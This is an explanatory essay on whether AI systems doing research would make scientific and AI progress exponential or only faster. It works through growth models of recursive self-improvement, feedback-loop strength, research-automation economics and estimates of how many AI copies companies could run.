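# Would AI that does research make scientific progress exponential or only faster?

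## What does each side claim?

AI systems have begun to do scientific research, and economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about how this will affect the pace of discovery. Some expect progress to keep accelerating as each advance speeds up the next. Others expect the same kind of progress as before, only faster. The debate began before such systems existed, but by late 2026 it is about working ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that one system solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He acknowledges that progress in mathematics has been greater in the parts where a computer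 can check the answer.

### Copies and straight lines

The case for acceleration starts from the fact that software can be copied. A human scientist takes decades to train, and that training is lost when the scientist dies. Once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, without breaks for sleep. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that each copy can carry the original's memory as well as its code. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies in place of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would be 900 times the mental labour.

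The argument for acceleration also requires that these workers can work on AI itself, because a large workforce alone would not make progress accelerate. Better AI raises research effort (the combined input of human work, AI work and the computing power for experiments), and more research effort produces better AI. The whole dispute centers on this feedback loop. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes company workforces of hundreds of thousands of AI systems whose only objective is to make themselves smarter.

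The reply is that adding researchers can make progress faster without making it exponential. Suppose a thousand researchers make one finding each per year. After ten years they have 10,000 findings, and a graph of the total is a straight line. Add 9,000 AI researchers who work at the same rate, and the total after ten years is 100,000. The graph is still a straight line, but ten times as steep. It bends upward only if the findings raise the later rate of discovery, by adding researchers or by making each one more productive. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that a large but finite number of human-level AIs at a large but finite number of workstations would produce "progress, but probably not a singularity", where a singularity means runaway progress.

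Sceptics can also argue that even linear progress takes ever more effort. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet held that science advances linearly although the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers took turns choosing the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could make with limited effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that speeds itself up with each discovery it makes about intelligence. If each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, their total value is finite, so there is a limit to how fast the AI can become. Because each new discovery is also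 worth less, the AI's progress slows towards zero unless it gets exponentially growing computing power.

Much of that result depends on Chollet's assumptions that the pool of discoveries is finite and that the shrinking factor is constant. He says that an infinite pool would give progress in proportion to effort, and that a rich enough pool could yield exponential progress at first. He answers the objection that science keeps opening new fields by assuming that the same model applies to the opening of fields. In a later interview, he made his case without the simulation, saying that one can always accelerate a problem-solving process, but no system exists in isolation, and speeding up one part makes another part the bottleneck.

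### Good's argument and the step it skips

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, still treated this as the basic argument 45 years later.

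Good's argument has a gap, despite his word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine gives one improvement. An explosion requires the process to repeat, as the philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and to do so without petering out. Chalmers made the missing premise explicit as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines would keep designing better machines forever, as Good imagined, but their intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

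Growth depends as much on how long each generation of AI takes to build as on how much better it is than the last. If every generation is 10% better and takes a year to build, capability grows by 10% a year, which is exponential. If every generation is 10% better but takes 10% longer to build than the last, capability grows in a straight line, because the improvements and the intervals between them lengthen in proportion. The yearly percentage rises only if each generation takes less time than the last. Ord calls this interval the generation time and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the interval shrinks rapidly towards zero. Good's passage doesn't estimate the generation time.

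In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Tom Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the loop and similarly conclude that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck. Writers use "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the loop, to mean anything from a technology that helps improve itself to AI research with no humans in it. For that reason METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, stopped using it as a technical term. METR instead asks whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, a growth rate that keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips.

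### Three shapes of growth

Over equal periods of time, linear progress adds equal amounts, exponential progress adds equal percentages, and faster-than-exponential progress adds rising percentages. The everyday meaning of "exponential", "very fast", doesn't distinguish between them. In the table, all three start at 100 and have the same first step.

| Period | Linear: +50 each period | Exponential: +50% each period | Faster than exponential: +50%, +75%, +100%, +125%, +150% |
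|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 225 | 263 |
| 3 | 250 | 338 | 525 |
| 4 | 300 | 506 | 1,181 |
| 5 | 350 | 759 | 2,953 |

After one period nobody could tell the columns apart. After five, the last is more than eight times the first.

People also talk past each other about whether the middle column "accelerates". It does in absolute terms, since its gains grow from 50 to 75 to 113, but not in relative terms, since its percentage growth rate stays constant. The philosopher David Thorstad draws this distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and adds that exponential growth can be quite slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most theorists of an intelligence explosion have therefore had in mind something like the right-hand column, often its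 most extreme version, hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one such model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and has no finite value at month 18.

No real quantity becomes infinite in a finite time, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen. The question is how far growth can follow a hyperbolic curve before it slows. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extended the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord's side could reply that a quantity can still grow enormously before it levels off.

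Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once and nothing else changes. Every column keeps its shape but grows faster. The gain per period in the linear column rises from 50 to a constant 100. The exponential column fits two periods' growth into one, so its rate rises from 50% to a constant 125%. The right-hand column goes through its rising percentages twice as fast. Seeing the gain double without knowing why doesn't show whether AI has changed the kind of growth either, because the exponential column's gain more than doubles between the first period and the third with no change in how research works.

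METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) allowed that this might be a one-time jump but thought that a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up could follow. To tell which is happening, one would need several measurements in a row and a record of how many chips and people the company added in the meantime.

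### AI progress and the rest of science

Discussions of this subject often fail to separate the question of whether progress in AI will accelerate from the question of whether discovery in physics, medicine and other fields will. Good combined the two as early as 1959, in the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, six years before his famous paper. He wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an explosion would occur, and in the same sentence he left "all the problems of science and technology" to machines.

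Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding ways to train a model more cheaply, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and accept that only the narrow ones might accelerate. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio argues that recent gains have come largely from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and that these gains don't show that models are getting better at choosing hypotheses or recognising a failed approach. Research that requires physical experiments also has to wait for those experiments to be completed.

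Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks the gains would spread to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat the record in machine translation, but it can also generate images. Developers first tuned reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method proved useful in many other domains. These cases are good evidence that an advance in AI research seldom stays in the task that prompted it, but weaker evidence about the rate of discovery outside AI, since they all involve work done on a computer.

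Science could also speed up while AI progress does not. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold every year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Laboratories could then afford what only the richest companies can run now, even if nobody built a more capable model. Genewein and colleagues note that the most advanced work might still need larger, more expensive models. Falling costs would multiply research effort for as long as they lasted, without AI having to improve itself at an accelerating rate.

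### What the vertical axis counts

Chollet saw progress in physics as linear because he was judging understanding, while the number of papers and patents grew exponentially over the same century. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential also depends on what is measured, though the data are better.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of AI capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is the computing power spent on training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for better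 algorithms, which gives 11.25, and they round this down to ten. The figure is rough, since some estimates of algorithmic progress run to 6 times a year, which would double the total.

So effective compute grows exponentially, but it is hard to measure how much ability it adds. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on harder tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are a choice. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 points and a version of GPT-5 150. The step from 130 to 140 may not be as large an increase in ability as the step from 140 to 150.

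The ECI has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The score is about *a* + *b* · log₁₀(compute), where *a* and *b* are constants, so each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the ECI rises by *b* points each year, so the same progress is linear on the ECI and exponential in effective compute.

The other common measure is the time horizon, developed at METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. If the time horizon doubled every year, from one hour to two, then four, then eight, its growth would be exponential in hours but linear in doublings, at one per year.

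Genewein and colleagues argue that exponential growth in effective compute produces linear progress if each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, and exponential progress if capability grows in proportion to compute. The truth, they say, may lie anywhere in between, and the feedback loop could push growth beyond exponential, at least until frictions set in. No capability index measures how useful an extra point is to a scientist. Ten more points might bring slightly better answers, or they might let a model finish a research project without help.

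Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This steeper line fits the sceptics' view that progress is only getting faster. But the same scores show a faster exponential when converted into the effective compute that the older trend would have needed to produce them.

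## When does research speed itself up?

The same benchmark scores can look linear or exponential, so economists begin with the causes of progress rather than the shape of its curve. They write an equation for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and what they already know, then work out how knowledge grows as a result. The simplest equation gives linear growth.

### From a straight line to an exponential

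Let A stand for the stock of knowledge and N for the number of researchers. The rate of discovery, dA/dt, is the amount by which A grows per unit of time. In the simplest case,

dA/dt = δN

where δ (delta) is what one researcher discovers in a year. In words, discovery depends only on how many researchers are at work. If N stays constant, A rises by the same amount every year, like the total for the thousand researchers who each make one finding a year. More copies of an AI researcher make the line steeper.

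Research speeds up if the number of researchers, N, grows. If N doubles every five years, the rate of discovery also doubles every five years, and the stock of knowledge soon grows exponentially too. When N stops growing, knowledge grows linearly again, at the rate it has reached by then.

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on a different assumption. The economist Charles Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reduces it to one equation:

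dA/dt = δNA

Each researcher's output is now δA, proportional to the whole stock of knowledge, A. The reasoning is that any number of people can use an idea at once, which is not true of a machine. Together, N researchers add δNA to knowledge each year, which is a growth rate of δN, so a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. If δN is 0.05, knowledge grows by 5% a year and doubles about every 14 years. Doubling the number of researchers would permanently raise growth to 10% a year, and a steadily growing workforce would make the growth rate keep rising.

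Romer's equation implies that economic growth should have kept speeding up as populations and research workforces grew during the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found this prediction inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries.

### When past discoveries help or hinder

Jones's answer was to leave open how much past knowledge helps. In its general form, his equation is

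dA/dt = δN^λ A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. At λ = 0.5, some researchers repeat each other's work, so doubling their number raises the rate by only 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent φ (phi) is the difficulty effect. At φ = 0.5, doubling the stock of knowledge makes each researcher 41% more productive. At φ = −0.5 it makes each one 29% less productive, as happens when people have already made the easiest discoveries. In Romer's equation, both exponents equal 1. In the straight-line case, λ is 1 and φ is 0.

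If N is constant and φ is below 1, A follows a power curve. In the long run it grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)), where t is time. When φ is 0.5, A grows as t², so 10 times as much time yields 100 times the knowledge. When φ is 0, A grows in proportion to t, which is the straight line again. When φ is −1, A grows as the square root of t, so it takes 100 times as much time to reach 10 times the knowledge.

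None of these curves is exponential, because the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(φ−1), which shrinks as A grows whenever φ is below 1. If φ is between 0 and 1, each discovery speeds up later ones and the curve bends upward, but the percentage growth rate still falls. A constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth only if φ reaches 1.

Now suppose that research effort grows by a steady percentage, n, each year. More researchers push the growth rate of knowledge up, and greater difficulty pulls it down. The two effects cancel when knowledge grows at n × λ/(1−φ). The fraction in this expression is the returns to research:

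r = λ/(1−φ)

If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, r is 0.71, so when research effort grows by 10% a year, knowledge grows by about 7%. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain r in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. They use cumulative input because a company that doubles its research staff overnight does not double its technology overnight. Economists can estimate r without estimating λ and φ separately, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort.

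These equations make precise the claim that AI will only make progress faster. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten once, and effort then grows at its old rate again. With λ at 0.5, the growth rate of knowledge at first jumps by a factor of 3.2, the square root of ten. An observer could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. But the extra discoveries use up easy opportunities, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. Knowledge ends up, and stays, about five times as high as it would otherwise have been.

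In Jones's model, moving a larger share of people into research also raises income but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Exponential growth eventually dies out in his model without population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches similar results in a newer model. It also finds that the innovation process can itself make growth unstable, so a temporary surge in discovery can happen without an outside cause.

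Some economists tried to restore lasting exponential growth by assuming that the number of product lines grows with the population, so that each line keeps the same number of researchers. Jones found that this works only if the number of lines grows in exact proportion to the population, which would be a coincidence. If the number grows more slowly, each line gains researchers and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, each line loses researchers and growth depends on population again.

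### Closing the loop

So far N has come from outside the equation. Better AI changes that, because it adds researchers. Suppose that AI does all of a company's research, that the company's chips stay the same, and that A now measures the efficiency of its AI software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so N grows in proportion to A. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this thought experiment to ask whether software alone could sustain an explosion. Putting A in place of N gives

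dA/dt ∝ A^(λ+φ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In words, better AI affects the rate of discovery in two ways. It supplies more researchers, which always helps, and it changes how hard the next discovery is, which may help or hinder.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ+φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as AI improves. If it equals 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises as AI improves, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

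The last condition, λ+φ > 1, is the same as r > 1 when φ is below 1. Subtracting φ from both sides gives λ > 1−φ, and dividing by 1−φ, which is positive, gives λ/(1−φ) > 1. This means each doubling of research effort has to produce more than one doubling of the technology. The extra software then supplies more than enough researchers to overcome the added difficulty.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

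| λ | φ | λ+φ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 times | 1,023 years | over a million years |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.15 times | 20 years | 101 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

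In the first row, AI improves AI, but progress is still linear. When the software becomes four times as efficient, the company can run four times as many AI researchers. At λ = 0.5 this doubles the rate of discovery, but at φ = −0.5 the greater difficulty of making further discoveries halves it, so the rate stays the same. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to produce exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

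In the second row, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. For the first few years this is hard to tell from exponential growth, since three doublings take three and a half years instead of three. But the twentieth doubling comes about 80 years later than it would under exponential growth.

Growth in the third row is exponential only because the exponents add up to exactly 1. In the fourth row, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1 unit of time, the total is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on, which never exceeds 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first.

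All four rows assume that research effort grows in step with AI software. If people still do part of the work, doubling the software might raise research effort by only half. To account for this, loop strength is r multiplied by the exponent that links research effort to better AI. That exponent is 1 if effort doubles when the software does, and 0.58 if effort rises by half. An exponent of 0.58 would reduce the loop strength in the fourth row from 1.4 to 0.82, and the acceleration would disappear.

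### Why growth never reaches infinity

If the first doubling in the fourth row takes a year, the twentieth takes 26 days, the fiftieth about ten hours and the hundredth 35 seconds. In those 35 seconds, AI researchers would have to find, test and install an improvement that doubled the efficiency of software already about 6 × 10²⁹ times as efficient as the original. No such software can exist, because any task requires at least some calculation and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Long before then, the remaining improvements would become fewer and harder to find, so φ would fall and r would drop below 1. Davidson and colleagues conclude that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-shaped curve.

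Human population growth is one example. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so doubling the population more than doubled output. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. Forecasters expect the population to stop growing before it doubles again.

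### Multiply along each loop, then add

AI development has several feedback loops, and one exponent cannot represent them all. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general test based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. The exponents λ and φ are elasticities. If λ is 0.5, then 1% more research effort raises the rate of discovery by about 0.5%.

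To apply the test, one draws an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects and labels the arrow with the elasticity. One then multiplies the elasticities along each loop that runs from the current level of the technology to its rate of improvement, and adds the products. If outside inputs such as staff and chips stay constant, growth accelerates when the total is above 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to research effort, and each 1% of effort adds 0.5% to the rate of discovery. The strength of the loop through AI research is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.4. Past discoveries also affect later ones directly, through φ, which might be 0.3. The total is 0.7, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that each 1% of capability adds 0.8% to research effort,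 the first loop doubles to 0.8 and the total rises to 1.1. Growth then accelerates, although neither loop is above 1 by itself.

Loop strength gives the same answer. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, r is 0.71. In the second case, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1.6% to research effort, so loop strength is 0.71 × 1.6, or 1.14. The two measures can differ, but they are always on the same side of 1 when φ is below 1.

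The arbitrary units of capability scores such as the ECI also don't affect the test. Changing the scale changes how much capability an algorithmic gain appears to add, but it changes the apparent value of that capability to research by the inverse factor, so the product stays the same. The test also doesn't require the full equation that links human work, AI work and computing power to discovery, because it uses only the elasticities at the current point.

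Even so, one of those elasticities, the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, is hard to measure. In a note on the paper, METR researchers call it the most uncertain relationship. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, the total is below the threshold, though they think it is rising. Davidson and colleagues likewise add the r values of separate loops, so loops through chips and money could bring the total above 1 even if the software loop alone fell short.

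### Growth spurts

Research that passes the test now may not keep accelerating, because elasticities change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that look like an explosion at first and then stall.

Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Halving the computing power used by the second part reduces the total from 100 units to 75, which makes training 33% more efficient. Halving it again reduces the total to 62.5, a further efficiency gain of 20%. The next two halvings add 11% and 6%. However much AI improves the second part, the total never falls below 50 units, so training never becomes more than twice as efficient. Efficiency can rise beyond that limit only if AI learns to improve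 the first part too.

A part can also reach a limit on how much it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels use 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect ones would only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work whose results people can check cheaply, such as making a finished model run faster. Better model designs are harder to verify, because a company may need an expensive training run to find out whether a design works. If AI mainly speeds up the first kind of work, the first years of AI research by AI could make the feedback loop look stronger than it will be in the long run. METR's note also mentions shortages of data and computing power as possible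 reasons an acceleration might not last, but it does not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Automating research one task at a time

The closed loop assumes that AI can do all of the research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones consider the stage before that, when machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. They assume that the tasks complement each other, so abundant machine work cannot fully make up for scarce human work. Output then depends mostly on the scarcest input, which is people.

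If machines take over some tasks and automation then stops, knowledge reaches a higher level but, with φ below 1, its long-run growth rate does not change. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows exponentially without any hiring, which has the same effect as an exponentially growing workforce. For example, 1,000 researchers spread evenly over 100 tasks have 10 people on each. When machines do half the tasks, there are 20 people on each of the rest, and when machines do three quarters, there are 40. Knowledge can then grow exponentially for as long as machines keep taking over tasks, without a growing population or a loop strength of 1.

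Full automation removes the human limit because machines supply all of the research effort, and the economy can afford more machines as its knowledge grows. Aghion and colleagues include no duplication penalty, so this is the closed loop with λ at 1. Any φ above 0 is then enough for acceleration, whereas with λ at 0.5, φ would have to exceed 0.5. In the simplest version of their model, growth becomes infinite after a time equal to 1 divided by the product of φ and the initial growth rate. With φ at 0.2, that is 100 years if knowledge starts out growing at 5% a year and ten years if it starts at 50%.

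Acceleration may not require full automation either, depending largely on how easily machine work can replace human work. If it can do so easily enough that no task is a strict bottleneck, growth can explode once machines do enough of the tasks. Suppose machines do half the tasks in research and half in ordinary production, and φ is 0.5. Growth then explodes if doubling knowledge raises output by more than 41%. Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong, but the economist Phil Trammell supplied a correct one.

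Aghion and colleagues are cautious about predicting explosive growth. Discoveries get harder partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything new. AI might escape this burden, since it can absorb far more of what people already know. Discoveries also get harder because earlier researchers made the easiest ones. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and say that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". On their account, a φ estimated from human research could be too low for AI, though AI would probably not remove all of the difficulty that the estimate reflects.

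Physics is another limit. Computers became about 10¹¹ times as fast between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much useful work a plant can get from heat. Economic growth did not accelerate over that time. If every product requires some step that intelligence cannot speed up, that step eventually limits how fast the economy can grow.

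Aghion and colleagues also describe a limit that comes from incentives. Suppose each innovation has a step that machines can do and a later step that needs people. If machines made the first step almost instant, new inventions would replace old ones so quickly that companies couldn't profit from paying for the human step. They would stop paying for it, and growth would taper off. This argument depends on people remaining necessary and on research relying on private profit.

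### Delay and human review

In all these equations better AI joins the research workforce at once. A real company has to check a discovery, train a new model that uses it and put that model to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model with both this delay and the losses along the way. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic, which shows whether an improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next round:

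R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after the development process, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements grow from round to round if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. When researchers count AI capability in doublings, R equals loop strength.

Human review affects χ. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half of the possible gain gets through, R is 0.75 and improvements fade. If 90% gets through, R is 1.35 and they grow. A company could therefore cross the threshold by evaluating AI-written research faster, without better AI. In Burtsev's account, most of the gain gets through if people check and adopt good results efficiently, and a fully automatic process loses most of it if its results fail evaluation, so people are not necessarily a bottleneck. Reviewers who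 keep up today may fall behind when AI produces ten times as much.

Delay limits how fast the improvements can grow, though it does not affect whether R is above 1. An improvement can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however many researchers a company runs. If R is 1.35 and each cycle lasts six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least 14 months to double. A fixed delay also keeps growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, as Ord found for the generation time. Forethought replies that cycles need not stay the same length. Training a new generation of models can take months, but better algorithms reduce the computing power a training run needs and could make it shorter.

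In Burtsev's basic model, more research effort speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that the loop is self-sustaining. A self-sustaining loop may also grow too slowly for anyone to notice if it has only just crossed the threshold. To find out whether a loop is self-sustaining, researchers would have to measure, over several cycles, how much each improvement in AI adds to the next one.

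Even a weak loop can bring superintelligence much sooner. In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With a loop whose R never exceeds 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner. With his strongest loop, both arrive within five years, less than six months apart. These dates are not forecasts, because he chose the settings to show the range of possible outcomes. Even in the strongest case, R eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder as AI approaches the limits of its current methods. A scientific breakthrough could raise those limits and start another episode.

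The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself and also picks up gains from the other worth 0.4. Either laboratory's improvements would fade if it worked alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1, so progress accelerates.

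## What do copies that work around the clock add?

In the closed loop, better AI software speeds up discovery partly by adding researchers. The number depends on a company's inference compute, the computing power it has for running finished models. People who expect acceleration often point to the size of this workforce. In an interview quoted in *Counting AGIs*, Tom Davidson estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies at once, each producing ten words a second, and that the number would grow tenfold with each generation. But one copy doesn't equal one human researcher, because it may work faster or slower and for more hours a day.

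### From chips to workers

To convert copies into human workers, one multiplies three numbers:

workers = copies running at once × speed relative to a person × hours relative to a person

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* provides most of the figures for a worked example using GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations to produce one token, the fragment of a word in which language models read and write. OpenAI could therefore produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined this range with an estimate based on ChatGPT's daily messages and arrived at 19 trillion a day, or 220 million a second.

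Suppose each copy writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum that users expect according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). About 6.3 million copies can then run at once. Their speed relative to a person depends on how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI's central estimate implies 2.7 million tokens for an eight-hour day, or 94 a second. A copy therefore works at 37% of human speed, but for 24 hours a day instead of eight:

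6.3 million × 0.37 × 3 ≈ 7 million workers

The leading AI companies together have around 10,000 employees, and not all of them are researchers.

Epoch AI's estimate of how many human workers OpenAI could match by running GPT-5 is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. People think at about 380 words a minute, so if a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a token of human thought, a day's work would take 240,000 tokens and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 can do.

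Research may also take more computing power than the average request, because an AI researcher has to keep track of a long project. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips worldwide could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, they could write 500 million a second, a fortieth as many.

### Which gains can a company repeat?

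Working around the clock triples an eight-hour workday, but this gain can't be repeated because a day has only 24 hours. In the simplest equation for research, progress is still a straight line, but three times as steep.

Agents also don't always use the extra hours. For *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, compete for two weeks in a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. The company told them to keep going without asking for help, but Claude Code spent about 22 hours of its first run waiting for a person to reply. Codex almost never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times.

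A company can also make each copy faster, but the same chips can then run fewer copies. To produce each token, chips must load the model from memory, and a single load can serve many copies at once. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 chips, going from 869 copies to 100 would make each one about 40% faster but cut total output by 84%.

A company can gain repeatedly from adding chips and making its models more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4 times a year, as companies install more and better chips. One year of this growth adds slightly more than working around the clock does, and three years multiply capacity by 39. Companies have to divide this capacity between research and paying customers, whose demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year.

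The feedback loop includes efficiency gains that the AI systems discover themselves, but chips that a company buys with outside money are an input from outside the loop.

### What ten times as many copies yield

The table shows what more copies add at two values of the duplication penalty, λ, if discoveries get neither easier nor harder to make.

| Copies | Rate of discovery at λ = 1 | Rate of discovery at λ = 0.5 | Time for ten years' discoveries at λ = 1 | Time for ten years' discoveries at λ = 0.5 |
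|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 10 | 3.2 | 1 year | 3.2 years |
| 100 times | 100 | 10 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

At λ = 0.5, a company needs a hundred times as many copies to make discoveries ten times as fast. If capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and all of it goes to research, the rate of discovery grows by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

This penalty does not apply to running the copies faster. If the copies and everything they wait for ran ten times as fast, ten years of research would take one year whatever the value of λ, because the same events would happen in the same order. However, experiments may not speed up when the researchers do.

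One reason for the penalty is that some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days, and 20 of those days are spent on steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A thousand copies can split the other 80 days of work and finish it in a couple of hours, but the project still takes at least 20 days, so adding copies can never make it more than five times as fast.

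Copies also get in each other's way. In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect let models call on helper agents. One model found its code unexpectedly changed and suspected a helper had edited the files they shared. It later told its helpers to analyse results and propose experiments, but not to edit or run anything. This avoided the conflict but left one agent to do all the testing.

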